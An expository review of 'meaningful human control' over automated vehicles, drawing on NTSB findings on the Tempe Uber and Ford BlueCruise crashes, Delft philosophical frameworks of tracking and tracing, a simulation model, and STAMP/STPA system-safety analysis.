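# Designing meaningful human control into automated vehicles through system-level feedback

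## What meaningful human control means on the road

An automated system is under meaningful human control when it behaves as human reasons require and somebody can answer for what it does, even if nobody operates it directly. Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase about autonomous weapons. Since the late 2010s, philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have applied it to road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. They want people to remain responsible for a crash even when a computer was steering. They also expect designers, drivers and governments to prevent more crashes if they know they are responsible.

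### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo SUV with its own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it computed that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what Uber had specified its braking to handle. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, leaving only the operator to intervene. She was looking down towards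 the console where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. NTSB does not assign blame, which is left to the courts. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation but charged the operator with negligent homicide. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only," and she received three years' supervised probation after pleading guilty to endangerment.

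The prosecutor had a point, since NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The wheel and pedals worked, and the operator could have used them at any moment of the 19 minutes the software had been driving. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, call this ability to steer and brake the vehicle operational control. They argue from accident analyses that a driver can have it and still lack meaningful control in an emergency. In Tempe, the company had software with known limits, had removed a layer of protection, and relied entirely on the operator for the remaining safety margin, with no effective way to keep her attentive.

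Drivers of ordinary cars have ended up in the same position. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist* describes this as probably the first US felony case against a motorist using partial automation. The official view has not changed since. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the car's self-driving feature on, which investigators have not confirmed. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the highway patrol responded that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility.

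### Supervised and driverless

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For questions of control, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the vehicle steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, drivers may stop supervising but must resume driving when the system signals them to, which researchers call a takeover. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The Tempe vehicle was a prototype for driverless operation, but its operator's job was close to that of a Level 2 driver.

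Every system short of Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving only at speeds up to 80 mph, on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, where lane lines are visible. Staying within these limits does not ensure that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E was within all of them on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, travelling at about 75 mph, when it hit a Honda standing in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why the car did not. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this because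 sensors at long range can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to react in those conditions either. Ford therefore allowed hands-free driving at speeds where avoiding a stopped car, a common hazard, depended entirely on the driver.

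The driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and a motorist ahead of him had swerved around it. He was looking at the navigation screen. The car's camera had warned him twice in the previous half-minute for looking away. But in the final five seconds the monitoring software rated him attentive, because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset its timer.

### The responsibility gap

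The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying worry in 2004 and called it a responsibility gap. We normally think it fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, which removes the usual grounds for blaming either of them. Later writers widened the term to cover any case in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible, or nobody knew that preventing it was their job. They also found causes besides learning, such as opaque software and the large number of people involved.

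Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci have since separated four kinds of gap, which Calvert and colleagues adopt for road traffic:

- A culpability gap exists when no person can legitimately take the blame for harm that an automated system caused.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer make sense of their own part in what a system did, or explain it to one another.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a decision by a public agency, such as a decision to allow a vehicle onto the road.
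- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design, use or deal with a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

The Tempe crash fits the last of these best. The court found somebody to blame, so in that narrow sense there was no culpability gap. But before the crash, too few people at Uber had treated the operator's wandering attention as a hazard they were responsible for managing.

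Some philosophers deny that automation opens any new gap in responsibility, and others doubt that every harm needs a responsible human. Calvert and colleagues accept that these critics may be right in principle, but reply that road traffic does not currently work that way. That seems a fair reply for anyone designing a car today, though it doesn't settle the philosophical question.

### Tracking and tracing

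The proposed remedy, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015 an open letter from scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and the phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to define it by two conditions, both of which a system must satisfy.

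Tracking is the condition that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Reasons are the values, norms, plans and intentions that the vehicle's behaviour should reflect, and the system includes the road, the rules and the humans as well as the car. BlueCruise meets the condition when a driver looks away and ignores a series of warnings, and the car then slows to walking pace or stops. The driver is doing nothing but wants to arrive alive, and the car's behaviour fits that wish. The condition was not met in Philadelphia eight days after the San Antonio crash, when another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. It was doing 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. But Ford did not require the car's speed-limit feature to be on in hands-free mode,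 and even when on, the feature could be set to allow 20 mph over the limit. The car followed its driver's choice of speed and did not respond to the public authority's reason for setting the limit.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts their own responsibility for it. That person need not be in the car. An engineer would meet this condition if they knew about the 65 mph cut-off and accepted a duty to keep hands-free mode off roads with faster traffic. So would a driver who had learned about the cut-off and watched the road accordingly. Tracing fails when the manufacturer has the knowledge but the responsibility falls on a driver who lacks it.

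San Antonio comes close to that, but the evidence is mixed. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention the cut-off. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, a Wall Street Journal article based on confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, found that Ford knew during development that some drivers misunderstood features or stopped watching the road. Ford answered that it had improved the displays and warnings before launch and had seen no sign of confusion since. NTSB judged that the San Antonio driver understood the system and its limitations, although its investigators never interviewed him. Ford also pointed out that NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, as Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is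 true, but a car can work as built while nobody who understands its limits takes responsibility for them.

### From a society's norms to a change of lane

Tracking leaves open which reasons matter and whose they are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answered with a scale that orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does at a given moment. Proximal reasons are close to the behaviour, simple and specific, while distal reasons are further from it and tend to be general.

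On the San Antonio trip, the most distal reason is a society-wide norm that nobody should die for the sake of a faster journey. A law or policy is closer, such as the 70 mph limit on that stretch of Interstate 10. A designer's choice, such as the 65 mph cut-off, is closer still. The driver's plan comes next, in this case to reach Houston with a stop to charge the battery. The most proximal reason is a momentary intention, such as to change lane. Only the order of the reasons matters, so somebody steering a rover on Mars from Earth has a proximal reason even though the signal takes many minutes to arrive.

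Designers can also use the scale to specify what should happen when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an illustration. The system should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and it should respond to the most proximal of the reasons that remain. In Philadelphia, these rules would have limited the car to 45 mph. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that this ordering favours safety over the driver's freedom and that other policies are possible. The first rule also needs revision because, taken literally, it would stop a driver from crossing a solid line to avoid a child. The traffic rule is more distal than the intention to swerve, even though the norm against killing is more distal than either.

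If control means responsiveness to reasons, taking tasks away from the driver can, counterintuitively, increase human control. A car that reliably stopped for stationary vehicles would respond to its driver's reasons better than one that relied on a tired driver to brake.

### Feedback, delay and the people involved

Engineers describe control through feedback loops. A controller acts on a process, observes the result, and adjusts the next action. A driver holding a lane, for example, turns the wheel, sees the car's new position, and steers again. The weak point is delay, because a correction can come too late to help. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers of automated vehicles needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over, and the operator in Tempe had left herself one second.

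Slower loops run outside the car, from events on the road back to the people who can change the vehicle or the rules. Calvert and colleagues map them in an Operational Process Design diagram. Delay matters in these loops too. Ford's data systems did not transmit airbag deployments, and the company learned of the fatal San Antonio crash on 8 March 2024, about two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an internet forum. By then a second fatal crash had happened, in Philadelphia on 3 March, although Ford could hardly have fixed the software in a week even if it had known of the first crash sooner.

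The people in these loops control different things. Drivers supervise and take over. Manufacturers decide what the vehicle responds to and what information it gives the driver. Regulators set the conditions for sale and testing and can demand crash reports, while road authorities set speed limits and maintain signs, markings and work zones. Remote staff in control centres can send a vehicle guidance or confirm its planned actions when it has no driver able to help. Other road users have no say in the design, but the system must handle their behaviour. The Honda's driver in San Antonio, for example, was probably far over the legal alcohol limit, which may be why he had stopped.

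Researchers disagree about where in this arrangement control lies, and there are four main views. Philosophers and traffic engineers in the Delft tradition say the whole traffic system is under control to the degree that its vehicles, roads and institutions follow human reasons. System-safety engineers locate control in the limits that each layer, from legislature to software, places on the layer below, and in the information that comes back up. Human-factors researchers hold that drivers have control only if people with ordinary attention and reaction times can exercise it. A fourth group places control of driverless vehicles with the regulators and companies that approve, monitor and assist them.

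## Control as following human reasons throughout the traffic system

In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, philosophers and traffic engineers in the Delft tradition ground control in human reasons, because they find the ordinary sense of controlling a car, steering and braking it, too narrow for automated traffic. On this view, people control a machine if they express their reasons in a way that reliably guides what it does. The most common way to do that is to design the machine with certain goals and values in mind at every stage. An engineer who wrote a car's braking software, or an official who regulated its use, can then share control of the car, and responsibility for what it does, on a road that neither has ever visited.

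There is a strong case for defining control by whose reasons the vehicle follows. This definition gives designers things to work on, such as software, warnings, speed limits and training. It also assigns responsibility to people with the power to act, and not only to a driver who may need many seconds to take over. If control instead required somebody at the wheel, the Tempe vehicle would count as controlled, since its operator could have braked at any moment, while a driverless taxi with a flawless record would count as uncontrolled. Classifying the vehicles this way would not help anybody prevent a crash.

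The same argument explains why the Delft researchers want to model people, vehicle and infrastructure together. An investigation of the Philadelphia crash that examined only the software would have found it working as Ford built it, and one that examined only the driver would have found an ordinary case of drunk driving. The more useful finding, that the work zone's speed limit did not constrain the car's speed, appears only when the road, software and driver are examined together. After reviewing automation in aircraft, ships and metros, Calvert and colleagues also concluded that studying one part of the traffic environment is not enough, because the parts keep influencing one another.

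### One chart for people, vehicle and road

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale runs from a society's values down to a driver's momentary intentions and covers only people. Calvert and colleagues call that a logical place to start but object that it neglects the vehicle, the infrastructure and the surrounding traffic. Their Integrated System Proximity framework, released as a preprint in 2023 and published as a book chapter in 2024, keeps the scale from distal to proximal and adds the vehicle and the infrastructure. For each of the three categories, the chart has one row for reasons and another for "system control components", meaning whoever or whatever acts on those reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had labelled the second row "human agents", but Calvert and colleagues changed the label because a traffic light can control traffic without being an agent.

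| Category | Reasons, from distal to proximal | Components, from distal to proximal |
|---|---|---|
| People | Values and norms; plans; intentions | Society; policymakers and designers; the driver |
| Vehicle | Vehicle law and the operational design domain; the goals and limits in the control software | Wireless messages to the vehicle; driver-assistance features; with the automated driving system at the centre |
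| Infrastructure | Road design and its readiness for automated vehicles; the goals and limits in digital road systems | Traffic management centres and roadside messages; signals, markings and signs |

The row for people is the original scale and now shows designers and policymakers explicitly. Designers and policymakers exercise distal control by shaping the reasons that enter the other two categories, for example when a policymaker influences the wording of a law. A driver exercises proximal control by steering when the automated vehicle cannot react suitably.

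In this account, a vehicle has only the reasons that people have built into it. They do this distally through vehicle law and the operational design domain. Ford, for example, built a judgement about acceptable risk into the car when it restricted hands-free driving to certain mapped highways. More proximally, engineers choose what the control software optimises and which limits it must stay within, such as a smooth ride with a minimum distance to the car ahead. The main component is the automated driving system, which consists of many control and optimisation loops. Calvert and colleagues stress that engineers program it almost entirely in advance. The vehicle may also receive information, and even driving guidance, from other vehicles, roadside equipment and traffic management centres. Calvert and colleagues classify these messages as distal control and driver-assistance features, which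 handle part of the driving task, as more proximal.

Roads also reflect human reasons. The distal end includes the reasons road designers express in the layout and the physical state of the road. It also includes the Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving guidelines, which road authorities can follow when deciding what a road should provide for automated vehicles. The proximal end includes the goals and limits in digital systems, such as a signal program that favours buses. The distal components are traffic management centres and the systems through which roads and vehicles exchange messages. The proximal components are traffic signals, lane markings and signs, including some signs that can change with conditions.

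Some of these placements are odd. A wireless instruction to slow down sits at the distal end, though it can take effect within a second. The state of the road surface is also distal, but the paint on it is proximal. The chart seems to use "distal" both for influences that are remote in time and for those that come from outside the vehicle. Calvert and colleagues admit that the placing of some components is open to discussion, but say the exact position isn't critical because the scale only serves to organise the chart. That is a reasonable answer for components, but it works less well for reasons, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules for settling conflicts depend on which reason is more distal.

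The two conditions of meaningful human control run in opposite directions on the chart. Tracing runs from people, who exert control by forming the reasons that the systems contain, to the vehicle and the infrastructure. Tracking runs from the systems back to people, because every component, from the driving software to a traffic signal, should follow human reasons as closely as possible. In the Philadelphia case, a designer using the chart would look for the link between a proximal component of the road (the sign) and a proximal component of the car (the speed-limit feature), and would find that the driver could switch the feature off. The designer would also look for someone at Ford who knew this and regarded it as their responsibility.

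### The diagram, arrow by arrow

Calvert and colleagues describe the chart as a static picture of a dynamic system. It shows only where reasons and control lie at one moment, so they drew the Operational Process Design diagram to show how people change them.

The vehicle is at the centre of the diagram, with two possible controllers inside it, the automated driving system and a human driver. Either or both may be present, and both can learn from what happens on the road, as the circular arrows show.

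An arrow runs to the vehicle from its designers, meaning everyone who helps design any part of it. This arrow also covers later design changes, such as software updates. Designers receive reasons from society, through values, norms and pressure when people dislike what they see, and from government and regulators, through policy and law. Government and regulators take many of their values from society, so another arrow runs from society to them. Regulators can also act on the driver, for instance by requiring training, or on the road. A manufacturer that trained its customers would have its own arrow to the driver.

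On the road, the vehicle interacts with other road users and the infrastructure. People can judge each interaction as desirable or undesirable, and these judgements serve as distal feedback. In the diagram, they reach the designers either directly or through society, which may press the regulator to act, and the regulator may then press the designers. Both routes were in use in 2021. Mercedes-Benz reported and fixed a fault that let drivers watch television while driving, whereas Tesla disabled video games in moving cars only after press coverage and a federal investigation.

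Calvert and colleagues identify designers and regulators as the groups with the most power to improve control. Designers have considerable freedom to act on their own, and regulators can force changes on everyone else. Cyclists and pedestrians appear in the diagram as part of the traffic that the vehicle meets. Their wishes for the vehicle reach its designers only indirectly, through society, the law or a bad encounter.

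### Human reasons plus a buffer

Calvert and colleagues sum up the designers' task in a single expression:

Reasons of the automated driving system → Human reasons + *b*

The arrow means that the reasons on the left should come as close as possible to those on the right. Designers can never copy human reasons exactly, so in many cases Calvert and colleagues advise them to add a safety buffer, *b*, to cover the difference. The buffer might be extra time to take over, which helps a driver who is slow to respond. It might instead be a request that the driver or an occupant confirm a manoeuvre before the car carries it out, which helps when the system may have misjudged what people want.

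The plus sign is shorthand for "and then be more cautious", since reasons are not quantities. It leaves out the risk that caution can add. With Ford's 65 mph cut-off, a larger buffer against hitting a stopped car would have reduced the buffer against being hit from the rear. Designers therefore have to decide which hazard the buffer is for, and the expression does not help them decide.

### Two kinds of updating

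Calvert and colleagues use the diagram to sort the ways control can improve. A change can be implicit, meaning it happens through experience, or explicit, meaning somebody decides on it. It can also come from close to the driving or from far away. They build the diagram on two of the four combinations.

In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the driving system learns from events on the road. For example, a driver who narrowly avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes sharply may keep a longer distance from then on, and so may a driving system that can learn. This learning can take years or happen after a single near miss.

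Explicit distal updating is a deliberate change from outside by someone with some responsibility for the vehicle. A manufacturer may send out a software update or issue a recall, and a regulator may change a rule or require driver training. Calvert and colleagues expect designers and regulators to make the most difference through this kind of updating because it depends on decisions.

They set aside the other two combinations. They regard explicit proximal updating, such as a driver switching on a speed limiter, as a short-term intervention and part of normal driving. Implicit distal updating happens when, for example, a road authority changes a road for its own purposes and automated cars happen to behave better on it. Because such improvements are accidental, designers and regulators cannot produce them deliberately, and nobody can rely on them when designing a vehicle.

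The two remaining kinds are less distinct than their labels suggest. General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that would coach drivers while they drive and adapt the car to their abilities. Calvert and colleagues class it as implicit proximal updating because the learning happens on the road, although engineers would design the whole process deliberately. A training course from the same company would be explicit distal updating.

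A more serious difficulty is that Calvert and colleagues define both kinds of learning as improvements, although drivers can also learn the wrong lesson. Someone whose car has handled a thousand miles without trouble may conclude that it needs no watching, and that too is implicit learning from experience. Calvert and colleagues discuss drivers' over-trust in automation as a reason for training, but their diagram uses the same circular arrow for learning that makes drivers safer and learning that makes them complacent.

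### From cars to any autonomous system

Simeon Calvert, the transport researcher who led this work, later extended it to autonomous technology in general. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviewed research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts, and compared meaningful human control with five related ideas. He then drew up nine principles and a new version of the diagram.

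Most of the principles carry over from the work on cars: the distinction between distal and proximal, tracing, tracking, a view of the whole system, and the two kinds of updating. The new or newly explicit principles are that designers should involve a broad range of affected people, state clearly what the human and the machine are each meant to do, apply the idea both when designing a system and when evaluating one already in use, and build in redundancy, meaning a backup for when part of the system fails. Calvert notes that redundancy was not part of the theory until then.

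In the new diagram, a "user" replaces the driver and, together with the technology, forms a system of joint human–machine control. External actors and physical surroundings make up the operational environment around them. Government makes policies and laws, and a separate regulatory authority oversees their use. User training has its own box, as a source of explicit updates to the user, similar to the software updates to the machine.

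The most useful addition for road traffic is a box for remote control and supervision. For a vehicle without a driver, the original diagram showed little beyond the software and the distant influence of designers and regulators. Calvert places the remote supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal, because this person is not with the vehicle but can affect its behaviour directly. The supervisor could also be an external system. Its role may be only to check that the technology works properly, or to serve as a backup if the user and the machine start to lose control. Other backups include the user and safeguards within the technology, such as one AI system that monitors another. Relying on the user as a backup needs care, since Uber did that in Tempe. Calvert proposes assessing each person's knowledge and ability before relying on them, with formal certification or licensing if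 necessary.

Calvert also responds to the engineer Mary Cummings, who has argued that human control over weapons is the wrong goal because people make mistakes when they work with automation and machines perform some tasks better. She proposes certifying the machines for those tasks instead. Calvert replies that the person who certifies a system takes on a human role in it and so falls under tracing, which makes certification part of meaningful human control. That may be right, but if every good safeguard counts as a form of human control, it becomes harder to use the idea to distinguish a controlled system from one that is merely safe.

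Calvert also gives designers a procedure for drawing a diagram of their system. They identify its parts and mark each as distal or proximal. They then work through the people and machines close to operation, the more distant people who influence them, the chain of control that tracing requires, and how the system will follow human reasons. Calvert concedes that this last step is the hardest to capture. The diagram can show who holds the reasons, but someone still has to define and validate those reasons for each system.

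### Arrows without delays or strengths

Engineers who analyse a feedback loop want to know how long a signal takes and how strongly the controller responds to it. Calvert and colleagues specify neither for the arrows in their account of the diagram. The labels in Calvert's later version name kinds of influence, such as "distal feedback" and "management & oversight", but not their times or weights. There is also no order of priority for a manufacturer whose own data conflict with public pressure.

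The omission matters because the same diagram describes a manufacturer that fixes a fault within a week and a competitor that takes five years. The diagram can help a designer notice a missing feedback route, but drawing every route does not show that a company has the vehicle under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a higher standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their definition, which Atay Kozlovski quotes in a paper discussed below, requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human moral reasons.

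Calvert and colleagues reply that a generic framework is meant to give the big picture. They agree that it needs more detail in every area, but say that this detail belongs in the design of particular systems. Calvert adds that the later framework is guidance, not a process to follow blindly. This is partly fair, because no single delay figure could suit every car and country. But they could still have required each user of the diagram to fill in the delays.

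The Delft group had in fact tried numbers earlier. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, simulated a highly automated car that wants to overtake a cyclist on a city street, and gave it a score for meaningful human control:

Control = tracking + tracing

Tracking is the sum of two reasons. One is the general wish to avoid an accident or a feeling of danger, which scores higher when the car is slower and has more room on both sides. The other is the occupant's wish for a short journey, which scores lower the longer the car stays behind the cyclist. Tracing is knowledge multiplied by capacity. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 as encounters accumulate, while capacity falls with the share of encounters that go badly. The car pulls out when

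2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > journey time

where the last two terms are the scores for the two reasons. As the car waits, the score for journey time drops, so a lower safety score is enough to set it off. Experience has a similar effect. With knowledge at 0.4 and no bad encounters, safety must exceed 1.25 times the score for journey time. With full knowledge, half of that score will do.

Calvert and Mecacci ran 200 encounters of up to a minute each. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and swayed from side to side, partly at random. The car's preferred speed was 12 metres per second, and once it began to overtake, it did not revise that decision. Whenever the cyclist swerved into its path, the program recorded a bad experience and added a centimetre to the gap it would aim for in future. Over the run, bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner, and the control score rose.

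This shows that a version of the two conditions can be programmed, but it is weak evidence that the score measures control. Part of the rise is built in, because knowledge grows with each encounter whatever happens in it. The printed safety formula also cannot be exactly what the program used. It takes the logarithm of each gap divided by the car's speed, which is negative when the gap is about a metre and the speed is 12 metres per second. The model raises negative scores to zero, so safety would be zero throughout and the car would never overtake.

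Calvert and Mecacci call it arbitrary to weight tracking and tracing equally and to add them, and say that no evidence favours or counts against these choices. But their reason for multiplying knowledge by capacity, that either is useless without the other, is also an argument against adding tracking and tracing. The philosophical account requires a system to satisfy both, yet a sum allows a high score on one to compensate for a zero on the other. The calculation also leaves out half of what tracing requires, because they assume that the driver or designers understand their own responsibility.

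The model's largest omission is at the distal end, where it leaves out law, social norms and moral standards because Calvert and Mecacci judged them too complex to include. These are what distinguish the Delft view from ordinary vehicle engineering. Calvert and Mecacci conclude, modestly and probably rightly, that control comes in degrees, that no system can have 100 per cent of it, and that a score is most useful for comparing a system with an earlier version of itself or with another system.

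### Whose reasons win

The cyclist simulation also has a problem that better numbers would not fix. The car balances its occupant's hurry against safety, and the cyclist has no say in that balance. The buffer expression has the same gap, since it treats "human reasons" as a single set. Regulators, manufacturers, occupants and other road users want different things, and in the diagram all their reasons reach the designers unranked.

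Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer one way to rank reasons, with two rules under which a proximal reason yields to a more distal one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts their example of Lucy, who asks to drive her automated car by hand on the way home. The car lets her, but its sensors then detect that she is not slowing down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes back control, and few people would object to that.

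Kozlovski, a philosopher at Delft, argues that many conflicts are not like Lucy's. Sometimes the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. More information will not settle the choice, because there is no common unit for weighing the two lives. If this happens often, Kozlovski says, giving every reason a proximity value assumes a unit of measurement that may not exist.

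Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could answer that their scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on the vehicle's behaviour, which people can often agree about even when they cannot agree about importance. But this answer weakens the rule, because if distance from the behaviour is not the same as importance, it is unclear why the more distant reason should prevail. The scale also cannot settle conflicts between equally distant reasons. For example, Ford's choice of a 65 mph cut-off set the lives of people in stopped cars against the lives of people in the traffic behind, and the reasons to protect each group come from the same norm against killing.

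Kozlovski considers two other proposals. The first is to let a system follow only good reasons, meaning those that justify an action, and ignore those that merely motivate somebody. That would allow a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed, but it might also allow the car to refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, which many people would find intolerable. The second is to set moral limits in advance, much as the operational design domain sets technical ones, so that the car never evaluates a passenger's choice of destination. Kozlovski thinks this helps but does not resolve the undecided cases that fall within the limits. Designers could make systems flag such cases for a human decision. That may suit a hospital or a hiring committee, but a car travelling at 75 mph has no time to ask, so somebody has to decide before it is on the road.

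*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports a related objection, that tracking cannot help to decide who is responsible for a system's behaviour. The argument is that a good reason is a fact, and facts are the same for everyone. A child in the road, for example, is a reason to brake whoever is in the car. Following such reasons therefore does not connect the system's behaviour to any particular person. If this is right, tracing alone has to establish who is responsible, and designers should not assume that someone is responsible for a car's behaviour just because the car behaves well.

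The Delft researchers leave open whose reasons should count. In a passage that Kozlovski quotes, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a question "on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree". In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, the Delft team writes that tracking alone does not show which people and reasons are relevant, and that deciding this is mostly a process for society that nobody can or should standardise once and for all. They offer the proximity scale to help sort people and reasons while that process continues. Calvert and Mecacci likewise expect human values and reasons to be nearly always in some conflict.

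It is hard to disagree that engineers should not settle such questions for everyone. But every car on sale already has an answer built in, because its software has to do something when reasons conflict. In the diagram, regulators are the only group that can impose an answer on all manufacturers. Where they have not, the manufacturer decides, and the owner's manual may not mention the choice, as the San Antonio case shows.

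## Control as safety limits enforced through layers of feedback

System-safety engineers begin by setting limits that a vehicle must never break, such as a minimum distance to whatever is ahead. They then work out who enforces each limit and how that person would learn that enforcement had failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out this approach in 2004. In her account, accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the limits, often because the people who could have tightened them never learned of earlier lapses.

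The best argument for this view is that crashes can happen when nothing is broken. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) explain in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that accident models since the 1930s have mostly described a chain of events. The car industry still reasons this way, from a malfunction to a hazard to an accident. But in the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect in the Volvo, and Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure. Even switching off Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because no standard required cars to have it. Analyzing the crash as a chain of events leaves the operator as the only faulty link, whereas Leveson's approach directs attention to everyone who was relying on the operator.

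Automation also undermines an assumption in the industry's own risk calculations. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for faults in car electronics, treats the risk of a hazard as a function of three things:

Risk = F(frequency, controllability, severity)

Controllability is the ability of the people involved, usually the driver, to prevent harm. The more a driver can do to prevent it, the lower the assessed risk. But Monkhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation makes drivers worse at noticing hazards and taking over. A manufacturer that counts on the driver may therefore be relying on an ability that its own product weakens.

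### Layers, limits and models

Leveson's model is called STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its main tool is the control structure, a layered map of who constrains whom and what information comes back. Legislatures are at the top, with government agencies, companies and managers below them, and a driver or a driving program near the bottom, acting on the vehicle itself. Control actions run downwards, such as laws, standards, training and, at the lowest level, a command to brake. Feedback runs upwards, as crash statistics, test results or sensor readings.

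There are usually two such hierarchies, one for developing the product and one for operating it. Maintenance and redesign connect them, since what happens on the road should change what engineers build. Ford took two weeks to learn of the San Antonio crash, which was a weakness in this connection.

Every controller also has a model of the thing it controls. A driver's model is a mental picture of the traffic and what the car will do next. A driving program's model is a list of objects with predicted paths, and a regulator's is a set of beliefs about how companies behave. Controllers choose their actions from these models, so a careful person or a correctly working program can still do something dangerous if the model is wrong. Feedback keeps the model accurate. In San Antonio, the monitoring software had the wrong model of the driver because it counted a 0.2-second glance as attention.

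The Functional Resonance Accident Model, an alternative to STAMP, attributes accidents to ordinary variations in performance that a system can no longer absorb. Monkhouse and colleagues value STAMP for bringing human behaviour into hazard analysis but find its diagrams complex. They propose a simpler diagram for a single vehicle, in which the driver and the automation share three levels of decision: planning the route, choosing manoeuvres, and steering and braking. They tried it on three driver-assistance features and concluded that it could help to find hazards but still needed an accompanying method, which STAMP already has.

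### Analysing a highway pilot

The method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, and has four steps. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, by Yang, Di and colleagues, shows well how it works on one function. Engineers from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex worked through the middle two steps for a highway pilot, a Level 3 feature for motorways.

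In the first step, analysts state the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a road user, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as being too close to the vehicle ahead. Yang and colleagues identified 13 hazards for the whole system.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which in Yang and colleagues' design has three levels of controller. At the top, the strategic controller sets the goal of the trip. It can prevent the trip from starting, prompt the user to take back control, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. Below it, the tactical controller decides on manoeuvres and produces a path for the next few seconds. The operational controller steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path, but does not check whether the path is safe. Cameras, radar and other sensors feed a shared model of the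 objects around the car. Yang and colleagues also treat the surrounding traffic as part of what the system controls, since the car can change what others do by signalling or sounding its horn.

In the third step, analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For braking, these might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example in a highway pilot |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The car does not brake for a vehicle standing in its lane |
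| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The car brakes hard for an overhead sign, with a lorry close behind |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts to brake when the gap is already shorter than its stopping distance |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The car releases the brakes because the vehicle ahead briefly drops out of the camera's view |

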